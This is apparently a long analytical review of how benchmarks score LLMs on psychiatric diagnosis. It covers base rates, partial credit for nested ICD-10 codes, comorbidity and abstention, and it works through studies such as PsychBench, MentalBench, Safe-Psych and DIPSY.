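A less accurate model can also find more cases. GPT-4o Mini had the worst accuracy for anxiety, 49%, but given its correlation of at least 0.16, it must have recognised at least 117 of the 150 people with an anxiety disorder. GPT-4.1 Mini, which had the best accuracy, can have recognised at most 105. GPT-4o Mini also wrongly flagged about three in five of the people without an anxiety disorder. It could still be the better model for a first screening before a clinical interview, depending on how many interviews the clinic can conduct.

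GPT-4.1 Mini was best on the three questions for which "no" was usually right and worst, at 57%, on the question for which "yes" and "no" were about equally common. We would expect this from a model that tends to answer "no". Zhu and colleagues call GPT-4.1 Mini one of the two most consistent models, but part of its lead probably comes from the base rates.

### Why the missed cases mention symptoms

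Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause of this reluctance in the short explanations that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote before each answer. They counted words for symptoms, for impaired functioning, and for protective factors such as coping and social support. For anxiety, explanations of missed cases averaged more symptom words than those of detected cases (4.2 against 3.5) and more protective words (1.3 against 0.7). For PTSD, explanations of missed cases contained 6.3 symptom words, against 4.7 for detected cases. From these counts, they concluded that the model identified symptoms but discounted them.

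The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a word count can include symptoms mentioned only to rule them out. According to the paper's sample explanation, there are no clear reports of "persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness, or functional impairment". Three of those terms are on the list of depression symptoms, so a simple count would include three symptoms that the explanation lists as absent. An explanation for a "no" on PTSD is likely to list absent symptoms too, such as flashbacks, nightmares and being easily startled.

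The rest of the analysis fits this reading. GPT-4.1 Mini was less likely to answer "yes" when an explanation for anxiety, depression or PTSD contained more symptom words, but the number of symptom words had almost no relation to whether the person really had one of these conditions. The finding on protective words is more plausible, because people with anxiety who describe supportive friends and a steady job may well look healthy to a model. Checking a sample of the explanations by hand could show how many of the symptom words were denials.

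### The same model in another clinic

Differences in base rates also make it risky to apply a score from one group to another. Suppose a detector identifies depression in 42% of people who have it and correctly rules it out in 93% of people who don't, which is close to the most that GPT-4.1 Mini can have achieved. The table applies this detector to three groups.

| | General screening | Zhu and colleagues' sample | Specialist clinic |
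|---|---|---|---|
| People with depression | 5% | 14.6% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% | 68% |
| Majority baseline | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| Flagged people who have depression (precision) | 24% | 51% | 86% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The detector is the same in each column, but its accuracy is highest in general screening, where it is least useful because three of every four people it flags do not have depression. Sensitivity and specificity are assumed to be the same in every column, so their average, called balanced accuracy, stays at 67.5%. In practice they can change too, because patients at a specialist clinic tend to have more severe and more obvious symptoms.

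Differences in base rates can also make a model seem to perform differently across groups. All five models classified depression more accurately in men than in women, with GPT-4.1 Mini scoring 91% for men and 82% for women. Depression is about twice as common in women as in men in the general population. If the sample had a similar imbalance, a model that rarely answers "yes" would be more accurate for men even if it was no better at recognizing depression in them. Sensitivity and specificity for each sex would show whether the models treat men and women differently.

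Benchmarks with many disorders have the same problem. Fouda and colleagues acknowledge that PsychiatryBench does not reflect how often disorders occur in practice, because textbooks include a larger share of rare, complex and "classic" cases. Presacan and colleagues found that models were generally more accurate on frequent or clinically prominent diagnoses than on rarer ones, although some of the rare diagnoses had very few cases. A test full of rare disorders could therefore underestimate how often a model would be right in an ordinary clinic, even though clean textbook descriptions raise the score. If benchmarks reported accuracy for each disorder, a hospital could weight the results by its own mix of patients.

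## Scoring labels that are nested inside one another

Accuracy for each disorder still treats all wrong answers alike. The teacher's ICD-10 code is F33.1. A model that answers F33.2, which differs only in calling the episode severe instead of moderate, scores zero, the same as one that answers schizophrenia. Several scoring rules distinguish these answers by giving credit for the levels a model got right, but the amount of credit varies by rule.

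### Three wrong answers under different scores

Suppose three models read the teacher's record:

- **Answer A is F33.2**, recurrent depressive disorder, current episode severe without psychotic symptoms. The disorder is right and the subtype is wrong.
- **Answer B is F31.3**, bipolar disorder, current episode mild or moderate depression. The broad group (F30 to F39, mood disorders) is right and the disorder is wrong.
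- **Answer C is F41.1**, generalised anxiety disorder. Even the group is wrong.

Exact match gives a point only if every level is right, so all three score 0. MentalDx Bench's joint accuracy is an exact match over two levels. *PsychBench* gives partial credit: 1 point for the exact ICD-10 code, 0.5 if only the first three characters match, and 0 otherwise.

Other measures come from research on hierarchical classification, the sorting of items into labels that form a tree. Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification*, describe a common approach, which replaces each label with a set containing the label and everything above it. The teacher's F33.1 becomes {F30–F39, F33, F33.1}, and answer A becomes {F30–F39, F33, F33.2}. If Y is the reference set and P the predicted set:

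- Hierarchical precision = |Y ∩ P| / |P|, the share of predicted labels that are right
- Hierarchical recall = |Y ∩ P| / |Y|, the share of reference labels that the model found

Answer A shares two of its three labels with the reference set, so its hierarchical precision and recall are both 2/3, and so is their harmonic mean, hierarchical F1. *Deep learning from the crowd Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* (2026) also uses hierarchical accuracy, |Y ∩ P| / |Y ∪ P|, which is the number of shared labels divided by the number of labels in either set. Tree distance is the number of steps from the answer to the correct label. Answer A is two steps away, one up to F33 and one down to F33.1.

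| Score | A: F33.2 | B: F31.3 | C: F41.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PsychBench's partial credit | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hierarchical accuracy | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Hierarchical F1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Hierarchical F1, with the ICD-10 chapter as a fourth level | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| F1 from the lowest common ancestor | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Tree distance (lower is better) | 2 | 4 | 6 |

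All psychiatric disorders are in the same ICD-10 chapter, so including the chapter gives answer C a quarter of a point just for being psychiatric. Kosmopoulos and colleagues object that every extra level shared by the answer and the label raises the score. They instead start at the lowest common ancestor, the most specific label that covers both, and ignore everything above it. For answer A, the lowest common ancestor is F33, so the sets shrink to {F33, F33.1} and {F33, F33.2}.

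Some of these scores also reward vague answers. A model that answers F33 without a subtype has a hierarchical precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.80, which is better than answer A. Guessing the subtype gives an F1 of 1 if the guess is right and 0.67 if it is wrong, so guessing raises the expected F1 only if the guess has more than a 40% chance of being right. Under PsychBench's rule, guessing doesn't lower the score, since a wrong subtype gets the same half point that a bare F33 presumably would. An answer can also be more specific than the label, and Presacan and colleagues accept F29.1 as correct when the reference label is plain F29.

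In 2013, Kosmopoulos and colleagues wrote that researchers had not widely adopted any of these measures. *Hierarchical confusion matrix for classification performance evaluation* (2023) still found no consensus, although hierarchical precision, recall and F1 had become common. A paper that reports "hierarchical F1" therefore needs to specify which levels the score includes.

### What 50% means in PsychBench

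PsychBench contains the records of 300 inpatients from three Chinese hospitals. It tested 16 models, mostly from 2024, and each model chose a main diagnosis from 77 ICD-10 codes listed in the prompt. The score is the average of the accuracy on the exact code and the accuracy on its first three characters. PsychBench calls the first three characters the disease category, but they identify what this report calls the disorder.

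The same score can therefore describe very different models. Here are three invented ones:

| Model | Subtype right | Only disorder right | Disorder wrong | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 150 | 0 | 150 | 50% | 50 points |
| Second | 0 | 300 | 0 | 50% | 0 points |
| Third | 75 | 150 | 75 | 50% | 35 points |

The first model gives a fully correct diagnosis for half the patients and misleads the doctor about the other half. The second model names the right disorder for every patient but never the right subtype.

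We can distinguish them by the standard deviation, which PsychBench reports alongside each average. If s is the share of patients with the right subtype and d the share with only the right disorder, the average score is s + d/2 and the average squared score is s + d/4. The average squared score also equals the squared standard deviation plus the squared average. GPT-4's average is 0.561 and its standard deviation is 0.404, so s + d/2 = 0.561 and s + d/4 = 0.404² + 0.561² = 0.478. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d/4 = 0.083, so d is 0.33 and s is 0.39.

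| Model | PsychBench score | Subtype right | Only disorder right | Disorder wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.1% | 39% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4 | 53.1% | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Hunyuan-lite | 31.5% | 17% | 28% | 54% |

GPT-4's published score of 56% is halfway between its accuracy for the exact code (39%) and its accuracy for the disorder (about 73%). When GPT-4 misses the exact code, it still gets the disorder right more than half the time, while Hunyuan-lite usually gets the disorder wrong.

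A blended score also makes experiments harder to interpret. When PsychBench prompted models to work through the ICD-10 criteria step by step, the diagnosis score fell. The score doesn't show whether the models got worse at identifying disorders or only subtypes.

### Why a shorter list of options did not raise the score

The models averaged 48.54% on this task and 48.42% on another, in which they chose a main diagnosis from only 26 broader options, most of them three-character codes. The PsychBench team notes that accuracy did not improve with fewer options.

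The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the first includes half points and the second is meant to be plain accuracy. The best model's standard deviation on the second task is slightly too small for scores of only 0 and 1, so a few answers may have earned partial credit there too. It is fairer to compare the second average with disorder accuracy on the first task, which was 73% for GPT-4 and 46% for Hunyuan-lite. Linear interpolation between the models in the table would put a model with the average score at about 64%. The models therefore probably did about 15 points worse at naming the disorder when they had fewer options.

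The shorter list removed few of the hard choices, because manic episode (F30), bipolar disorder (F31), depressive episode (F32) and recurrent depressive disorder (F33) are all separate three-character codes, and 185 of the 300 patients have one of them. A shorter list mainly removes the need to judge severity and other details of the current episode.

That explains why accuracy did not rise, but not why it fell. One likely reason is that the second task required the model to name a main diagnosis and two alternatives, then write an analysis comparing them. If F32 and F33 both seemed plausible, the model could list both and lose the point by putting them in the wrong order. The longer list may have helped accuracy, though, because names such as "recurrent depressive disorder, current episode moderate" indicate what to look for. Running the first task's prompt with the second task's list would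 show how much the options affect accuracy.

Identical scores on the two lists would not mean equal skill, because the majority baselines differ. On the shorter list, always answering F32 would be right for 76 of the 300 patients, or 25%. On the longer list, always answering with one subtype of F32 would be right for between 13% and 25%, depending on how many of those 76 patients have that subtype.

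### Errors that lose half a point and errors that lose a whole one

PsychBench's error analysis for the 77-option task attributes 64% of errors to misjudged symptoms, 18% to the course of the illness, 11% to misjudged severity and 6% to unclear diagnoses. The course errors mainly involved confusing a first depressive episode with recurrent depressive disorder. These have different ICD-10 codes, F32 and F33, so a model that confuses them scores 0, while a model that gets only the severity wrong scores half a point.

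With 26 options, course errors became the largest group at 33%, followed by symptom errors (26%) and misunderstood diagnostic criteria (21%). In one example, the model correctly described the patient's repeated depressive episodes but did not diagnose the recurrent disorder. This fits the idea that the shorter list kept the choices that depend on a patient's history.

Severity probably accounts for only a small part of the half points. For GPT-4, answers that got only the disorder right make up 55% of imperfect answers, far more than the 11% attributed to severity in the error analysis. That analysis may cover a different mix of models, or may not count half-point answers as errors. But if the figures are comparable, many half points went to answers that missed psychotic symptoms or misidentified the current episode in bipolar disorder, which can be serious mistakes.

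### When partial credit reorders a ranking

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied hierarchical F1 to general medicine in *H-DDx*. They gave 22 models 730 synthetic patients and asked for five possible diagnoses for each. MediPhi, a medical model, ranked 20th on top-5 accuracy, which only checks whether the patient's actual diagnosis is among the five, but second on hierarchical F1. Lim and colleagues conclude that conventional scores undervalue models whose wrong answers are close to the right one.

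Their comparison changes two things at once, because their F1 also compares the model's whole list with a reference list of plausible diagnoses. In one of their examples, the patient has bronchiectasis, a lasting widening of the airways. GPT-4o named it but scored 0.21, while MediPhi missed it and scored 0.57, largely because it named bronchitis, tuberculosis and lung cancer, which are also on the reference list. An ordinary F1 would also give credit for those matches. The 22 models scored between 0.29 and 0.37, so a small difference in score could move a model many places in the ranking.

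Across the models, F1 was about 60% for the ICD-10 chapter, 40% for the block, 30% for the three-character code and 10% to 20% for the full code. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), by contrast, a model trained for coding stayed stable down to fine-grained classes and lost accuracy mainly at the exact code. A single blended score would hide this difference. Presacan and colleagues avoid this by reporting accuracy separately for each level.

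### The tree is a choice

Lim and colleagues justify partial credit by arguing that diseases on the same ICD-10 branch usually share an organ system, a mechanism or a cause. The argument has exceptions even in general medicine, since ICD-10 files tuberculosis under infections and most pneumonia under respiratory diseases. Lim and colleagues accept that ICD-10 may miss clinical nuances and plan to try other classifications. The argument is even weaker in psychiatry, because the causes of most disorders are poorly understood. The manuals have grouped disorders largely by symptoms and have changed the groups over time.

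The table shows how the same three mistakes look under four manuals.

| Mistake | ICD-10 | ICD-11 | DSM-IV | DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar type I disorder called recurrent depression | Group right | Group right | Group right | Group wrong |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder called generalised anxiety disorder | Group right | Group wrong | Group right | Group wrong |
| Single depressive episode called recurrent depression | Group right, disorder wrong | Group right, disorder wrong | Disorder right | Disorder right |

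The first mistake counts as a category success on Sun and colleagues' MentalDx Bench, which uses ICD-11, but it would count as a category failure on a DSM-based benchmark such as *MentalBench* if that benchmark scored DSM-5 chapters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the wrong disorder for 58 of the 97 records of mood disorders. If it had confused bipolar and depressive disorders in all 58, scoring the same answers by DSM-5 chapter would lower its category accuracy from 81% to 73%. The real drop would be smaller, because some of the 58 must be other mistakes.

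DSM-IV listed obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) among the anxiety disorders, and ICD-10 put it in a large block with anxiety, stress-related and somatoform disorders. DSM-5 and ICD-11 moved it to a separate group with related conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Some researchers still pool OCD with anxiety disorders, as Zhu and colleagues did in their interview study.

The third mistake matters most for PsychBench, whose scoring ignores the broad groups. DSM-5 treats single and recurrent depression as one condition, major depressive disorder, and records the difference as a specifier. Most of the course errors would therefore count as the right disorder under DSM-5, but they score 0 under PsychBench's ICD-10 rule.

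PsychBench also departed from its own rule when grading psychiatrists' answers. In a separate part of the study, 60 psychiatrists diagnosed some of the same patients, and a specialist graded their answers from 1 to 5. In one sample case, a 58-year-old man had a first depressive episode with psychotic symptoms (F32.3). A psychiatrist who answered F33.3, the recurrent form, got a 2, which is poor but not the lowest grade, while a model with the same answer would get no credit.

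### Weighting errors by their consequences

How close two diagnoses are in a diagnostic tree is a poor guide to how much harm confusing them can do. The table compares PsychBench's credit for four mistakes with their likely effect on treatment.

| Correct diagnosis | Answer | Credit | Likely effect on treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| F32.1, single episode, moderate | F33.1, recurrent, moderate | 0 | Small for the current episode, though it may affect how long treatment continues |
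| F33.3, recurrent, severe with psychotic symptoms | F33.2, the same without psychotic symptoms | 0.5 | The patient may not get an antipsychotic |
| F31.1, bipolar, currently manic | F31.4, bipolar, currently severely depressed | 0.5 | The patient may get an antidepressant during mania |
| F31.4, bipolar, currently severely depressed | F33.2, recurrent depression, severe | 0 | The patient may get an antidepressant without a mood stabiliser |

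The first mistake is probably the least harmful of the four, but it scores lower than the second and third. Hierarchical F1 gives the first and fourth mistakes the same 0.33, although the fourth is much more dangerous.

Tree distance is also the same for a mistake and its reverse, even though their consequences can differ. Misdiagnosing bipolar depression as recurrent depression can lead to treatment that triggers mania. The reverse mistake exposes the patient to the side effects of a mood stabiliser or antipsychotic that they may not need.

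An alternative is to assign a cost to each kind of mistake and add up the costs. Suppose two models diagnose 100 patients who are all currently depressed, some with bipolar disorder and some with recurrent depression:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder called recurrent depression | 12 | 5 |
| Recurrent depression called bipolar disorder | 4 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 77% |

If a missed case of bipolar disorder is r times as bad as a false one, the total penalty is 12r + 4 for model P and 5r + 18 for model Q. Model Q is better when r is greater than 2, although it makes more mistakes. Model P would still score higher with partial credit, because all the mistakes are between the same two disorders.

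As with missed crises and false alarms, the right value of r depends on how the answer will be used. A missed case is less dangerous if a psychiatrist will ask about past mania before prescribing anything than if a general practitioner acts on the answer directly. Readers can apply their own value of r only if a benchmark publishes the number of mistakes of each kind.

*MTDiag* (2026), a dataset of diagnostic conversations, includes harm among its measures. It also flags an answer that matches any of the patient's secondary diagnoses as clinically consistent instead of wrong, wherever that diagnosis sits in the tree.

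PsychBench's models also recommended drugs for the same patients, which gives some direct evidence about the consequences of wrong diagnoses. The most common problem, at 33% of the errors the team identified, was treatment that conflicted with the patient's current condition, often an antidepressant for someone with pronounced manic or psychotic symptoms. The team could check how many of these recommendations followed a wrong diagnosis, and whether that diagnosis had earned half a point. On average, the models' first choice of drug matched the doctors' only 11% of the time, but this is a poor measure of harm because several drugs can suit the same patient.

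## Cases with several diagnoses or too little information

Scoring that gives partial credit for a near miss still assumes that each patient has one correct code. A benchmark with a single label per case assumes that the patient has exactly one disorder and that the text contains enough evidence to identify it. Neither assumption holds for many people who see a psychiatrist.

Small changes to the teacher's record can make the assumptions fail. If she also had frequent panic attacks and lived in fear of the next one, she would probably have two disorders, and the right answer would list both. If her record left out the sentence about never having had unusually high mood, recurrent depressive disorder and bipolar disorder would both remain possible. She would have only one of them, and a good clinician would ask about past mania before choosing. If the record mentioned only low mood and poor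 sleep, it would not justify any diagnosis.

Benchmark makers have often left out such cases, as Sun and colleagues did in MentalDx Bench, or pooled them in one "mixed" group, as Xu and colleagues did in their four-label task.

### How MentalBench varies the evidence

*MentalBench* controls the amount of evidence in each case. It starts from a graph of DSM-5's rules for 23 disorders, which records the symptoms, counts and durations that each disorder requires. The graph also covers 87 pairings of disorders that clinicians have to tell apart, with the finding that raises the question, the key difference and the rule for deciding between them. For example, manic symptoms in someone with depression raise the question of bipolar I disorder, and the answer depends on whether the symptoms amount to a current or past manic episode.

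Three LLMs then turned combinations of these facts into 24,750 invented cases, each with four possible answers.

| Type | Text | Cases | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chart | A clinician's summary in which the patient meets every criterion | 1,725 | One disorder |
| 2, self-report | The patient's own words, usually with fewer symptoms | 3,450 | One disorder |
| 3, open | The patient's own words, with nothing to separate two disorders | 6,525 | Both disorders |
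| 4, settled | The same kind of text, plus the fact that separates them | 13,050 | One disorder |

In one example, a nurse has felt low and exhausted for two months, believes they have a gift for healing, and notices a foul odor that nobody else can smell. The open version fits both schizophrenia and major depression with psychotic features. One settled version points to schizophrenia because the belief and the smell are there every day regardless of mood, and the other points to depression because they disappear on good days.

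"Settled" means that the text favours one disorder over its rival, though the patient may not meet the full criteria. DSM-5 requires six months of illness for schizophrenia, so a strict clinician would not give the nurse that diagnosis after two months. In another sample, the only correct answer is major depressive disorder, although the patient has four symptoms and DSM-5 requires five. A model that applied the thresholds exactly would have to reject all four options.

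### One answer or two

The prompt asks for the single best answer for charts and self-reports. It asks for one or more answers for open and settled cases, where a response is correct only if it names exactly the right set. The table shows accuracy for four models from 2025 and two invented systems that never make any other kind of mistake.

| System | Charts | Self-reports | Open | Settled | Overall |
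|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.32% | 91.16% | 14.99% | 74.84% | 62.69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.38% | 90.43% | 22.48% | 70.30% | 62.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.91% | 88.20% | 35.16% | 59.82% | 59.65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.87% | 84.09% | 52.51% | 9.20% | 36.85% |
| Invented: always gives one answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 74% |
| Invented: gives two answers whenever the prompt allows it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 47% |

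A hypothetical system that always gives one answer must score zero on open cases, and a system that always gives two must score zero on settled cases. Neither can detect whether the evidence is complete, yet their overall scores differ by 26 points because settled cases make up 53% of the benchmark. Each pair of disorders yields one batch of open cases and two batches of settled cases, one for each disorder that could turn out to be right.

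The overall score therefore favours models that commit to one answer. If all four types counted equally, Claude's lead over Gemma would shrink from 26 points to 9, and Claude would fall from first place to fourth, less than a point behind GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The published precision and recall also show roughly how many disorders each model named per case. The ideal is two for open cases and one for settled ones. Claude named about 1.2 in open cases and 1.1 in settled ones, and Gemma named about 2.0 and 1.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest difference of the six models with published figures, with 1.5 and 1.3. Claude named the correct pair in 15% of open cases, but it added a wrong disorder to the right one in about 18% of settled cases, a similar rate.

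A system that always identified the two candidate diagnoses and the better fit, but chose at random whether to name one or both, would average 50% over open and settled cases. All 22 models scored lower, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 47.5%.

### Whether the prompt is to blame

The prompt may have misled the models by instructing them to determine "whether a single diagnosis or multiple diagnoses are correct". To a clinician, several correct diagnoses would normally mean comorbidity, but the two answers to an open case are alternatives. Some of these pairs cannot occur together, since a manic episode rules out major depressive disorder. A clinician who took the prompt literally would choose the likelier disorder and score zero. The team also blurs this distinction when it calls a missing second answer a missed comorbidity.

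The team tested three versions of the instruction, but only on settled cases. Models did well when instructed to choose only one answer, but did poorly when instructed to choose all that applied, or one or more. The team concludes that the models have learned about the disorders but cannot work out from the evidence how many diagnoses fit.

Part of that improvement was inevitable, because the single-answer prompt prevents the most common mistake, which was listing other disorders alongside the right one. Gemma included the right disorder in 96% of settled cases but gave it alone in only 9%. The prompt removes the extra disorders whether or not the model has a basis for excluding them.

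The question's wording could explain Claude's low score on open cases, because a careful reader who took "correct" to mean "present in this patient" would also score low. But Gemma's 9% on settled cases is a failure under either reading, because those cases contain the fact that rules out the second disorder. The team also has a prompt that asks which diagnoses are "consistent with the patient's presentation". Running the open cases with that prompt would show how much of Claude's low score comes from the wording.

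### When the patient has two disorders

MentalBench contains no patients designed to have two disorders at once, and its paper lists comorbidity among the benchmark's limitations. Yet comorbidity is common. *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues* (Wan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites a Dutch study in which 67% of people with a primary diagnosis of depression also had a current anxiety disorder.

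*Still Not Quite There!* (Hengle, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) introduced ANGST, an early attempt to test models on co-occurring conditions, because most datasets treated mental health conditions as mutually exclusive. Psychologists marked 2,876 Reddit posts as showing depression, anxiety, both or neither. No model tested at the time, including GPT-4, exceeded an F1 of 72% on this four-way choice.

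Some of that shortfall comes from the labels, since the two main annotators had a kappa of 0.62 for depression and only 0.44 for anxiety. Posts showing both conditions are also hard to tell from posts showing depression alone by vocabulary. Hengle and colleagues compared word frequencies using a measure that is 0 when two groups use words identically. The difference between these two groups was only 0.002, compared with 0.036 between posts showing both conditions and posts showing neither.

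A "both" label means that a post shows signs of both depression and anxiety. The writer may still have only one disorder, because DSM-5 has a specifier, "with anxious distress", for depression accompanied by tension and worry.

Wan and colleagues used posts by Reddit users who had reported several disorders to write 502 synthetic patient records, covering six combinations of depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and ADHD. LLMs then played doctor and patient in interviews based on the SCID, and 3,000 of these interviews make up the PsyCoTalk dataset.

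The guided interview system named exactly the right set of disorders for 31% of patients, compared with 22% for the same model (Qwen2.5-72B) without guidance. The F1 values for single disorders are much higher, mostly because of the base rates. The table compares them with the F1 values of a system that answers "yes" for every patient, assuming the test used all 502 records equally.

| Disorder | Records that include it | F1 of always answering "yes" | F1 of the guided system |
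|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 447 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Anxiety | 361 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| ADHD | 222 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Bipolar disorder | 139 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The system beats this baseline only for ADHD. Its exact-match score has the same problem, because always answering "depression and anxiety" would be right for 141 of the 502 records, or 28%.

The reference labels also conflict with DSM-5, which excludes diagnosing bipolar disorder and major depression together. All 139 records with bipolar disorder also list major depression. People may well report both on Reddit, for instance because a doctor changed their diagnosis from depression to bipolar disorder. But a model that applied the exclusion correctly would lose the point on 28% of the records.

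The interviews in the dataset may not match the patients either. Wan and colleagues generated about 5,000 and kept those that ended in any of the six combinations of diagnoses, even if the patient's record listed a different one. If the 31% applies to all the generated interviews, about half of the 3,000 they kept end with diagnoses that differ from the patient's record.

### Asking for more or declining to answer

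Safe-Psych (Presacan and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark of Romanian hospital notes in which declining to diagnose can be the right answer. Each note has up to five sections, which cover, in order, symptoms on arrival, psychiatric history, a psychiatric examination, psychological tests and other relevant diagnoses. Two psychiatrists decided whether each note supported a diagnosis and, if so, after which section it did. A third settled their disagreements.

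In one test, nine LLMs received the whole note and an instruction to abstain unless it had enough information for a diagnosis. The table gives averages for the four models that Presacan and colleagues ran five times.

| Model | Abstained when information was insufficient | Abstained when information was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 76% | 58% |
| Qwen3 32B | 31% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 14% |
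| Med42 8B | 8% | 5% |

A model that abstained at random would have the same figure in both columns. All four models did somewhat better, but the differences between the columns are small. GPT-5.4's rates imply a kappa of between 0.1 and 0.2 with the reference labels, while the two psychiatrists had a kappa of 0.59 with each other on the same question. The estimates for insufficient notes are less stable, because both psychiatrists judged only 9% of the notes insufficient.

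When a model may abstain, its accuracy is also hard to interpret without the share of cases it answered. Presacan and colleagues score only the notes that a model diagnosed. Mistral named the right broad group for 88% of the notes it diagnosed, and GPT-5.4 for 86%. But Mistral diagnosed only about 42% of the notes with sufficient information, so it gave the right group for roughly 37% of all such notes, compared with 73% for GPT-5.4.

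In another test, the models received the notes one section at a time and could ask for more information instead of diagnosing. When the psychiatrists thought the first section was not enough, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral asked for more in over half of cases, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than one in ten. Premature diagnoses were also less accurate than timely ones.

The prompt in this test told the models to provide a diagnosis and an ICD-10 code, though it added that more information might follow. The test counted a diagnosis given in response as premature, even if the model called it "provisional", because the automated judge treated provisional diagnoses as commitments. Clinicians often record provisional diagnoses and then continue their assessment, so some of the responses counted as errors match normal practice.

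A prompt that invited the models to ask for more information reduced early diagnoses, but the models then left more patients undiagnosed, which suggests that the prompt's wording is only part of the problem. More reasoning did not fix the problem in Gemini 2.5 Flash either. The model diagnosed 24% of the cases with insufficient information when it used no reasoning, 19% with a small reasoning budget and 23% with a large one, and it still abstained on about 70% of the cases with sufficient information.

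### Gathering the missing evidence

In Safe-Psych, a model that requests more information receives the next section of the note, whatever it requested. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model requests more information when it needs it, but not whether it can request the right information.

In the simulated interviews of *DIPSY*, the evidence that the model acting as doctor gets depends on its questions. The patient opens with one complaint. For each question, the simulator identifies the relevant item in the patient's hidden profile and gives only that item to the LLM that writes the patient's reply, so the patient cannot volunteer the rest. The doctor model has up to 20 turns.

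The three strongest models reached similar accuracy in different ways. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 turns and collected 73% of the evidence its final diagnosis required, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 8 turns and collected 69%. Llama 3.3 70B, the least accurate model, used almost all its allowed turns but asked the fewest useful questions.

In 30% of its interviews, Llama also named the wrong disorder after gathering sufficient evidence for that disorder. A doctor could make the same mistake with the bipolar version of the teacher by confirming six real symptoms of depression but never asking about mania. The evidence score covers what the named disorder requires, and the graph stores the exclusion of mania separately, in the rules for telling pairs of disorders apart.

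DIPSY still makes the single-label assumptions, because the right answer for its patients is never "two disorders" or "no diagnosis".

Real participants do not come with that guarantee. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, tested LLM interviewers on simulated patients and on 101 adult volunteers in Iran. In their system, an interviewer keeps private notes and can look up ICD-11 criteria and expert-written guidance, and a separate agent then reads the transcript and lists up to three diagnoses, or none. They compared this system with the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra, given simpler prompts and no tools.

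The simulated patients came from MentalDx Bench records. On the 81 patients held back for the final test, the full system's first diagnosis was right for 49 (60.5%) and the simpler version's for 42 (51.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. In the 53 cases used for development, changing only the interviewer raised correct first diagnoses from 39 to 44, while changing only the agent that read the transcript raised them to 40. For this model, better questions seem to have helped more than better analysis of the same answers, although the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite pattern.

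Two psychology experts did much better when they interviewed 30 other simulated patients with the same limit of 16 exchanges. Their first diagnosis was right for 29. Those 30 may have had disorders that were easier to diagnose than those of the 81 in the final test, but the result still suggests that 16 exchanges are often enough to reach the right diagnosis.

With the volunteers, the main question was whether to give a diagnosis at all. Two psychologists read each transcript and judged that 43 of the 101 supported one. The full system agreed with them on this question in 79.6% of its 49 interviews, and the simpler version did in 65.4% of its 52. Always withholding a diagnosis would have matched the psychologists in 59% and 56% of those interviews, respectively. The two groups were small and contained different people, so chance could also explain the gap between the two versions.

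Mohammadi and colleagues provide stronger evidence by running both versions of the diagnosing agent on the same transcripts, from all 101 interviews. The psychologists thought 58 of the transcripts did not support a diagnosis. The full version withheld a diagnosis on 39 of these, and the simpler version on 27. The full version's greater caution did not make it less accurate on the other 43 transcripts, where its first choice matched the psychologists' 29 times, compared with 26 for the simpler version.

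Agreement between the psychologists and the system on a transcript doesn't show whether the interviewer missed a necessary question. If the interviewer never asked about past mania, both could settle on depression and be wrong. This is a concern because the psychologists rated the full system's interviewer slightly lower than the simpler one on diagnostic questioning (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5), although they preferred its rapport and flow. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that detecting such omissions would take independent clinical assessments that can gather evidence beyond the transcript.
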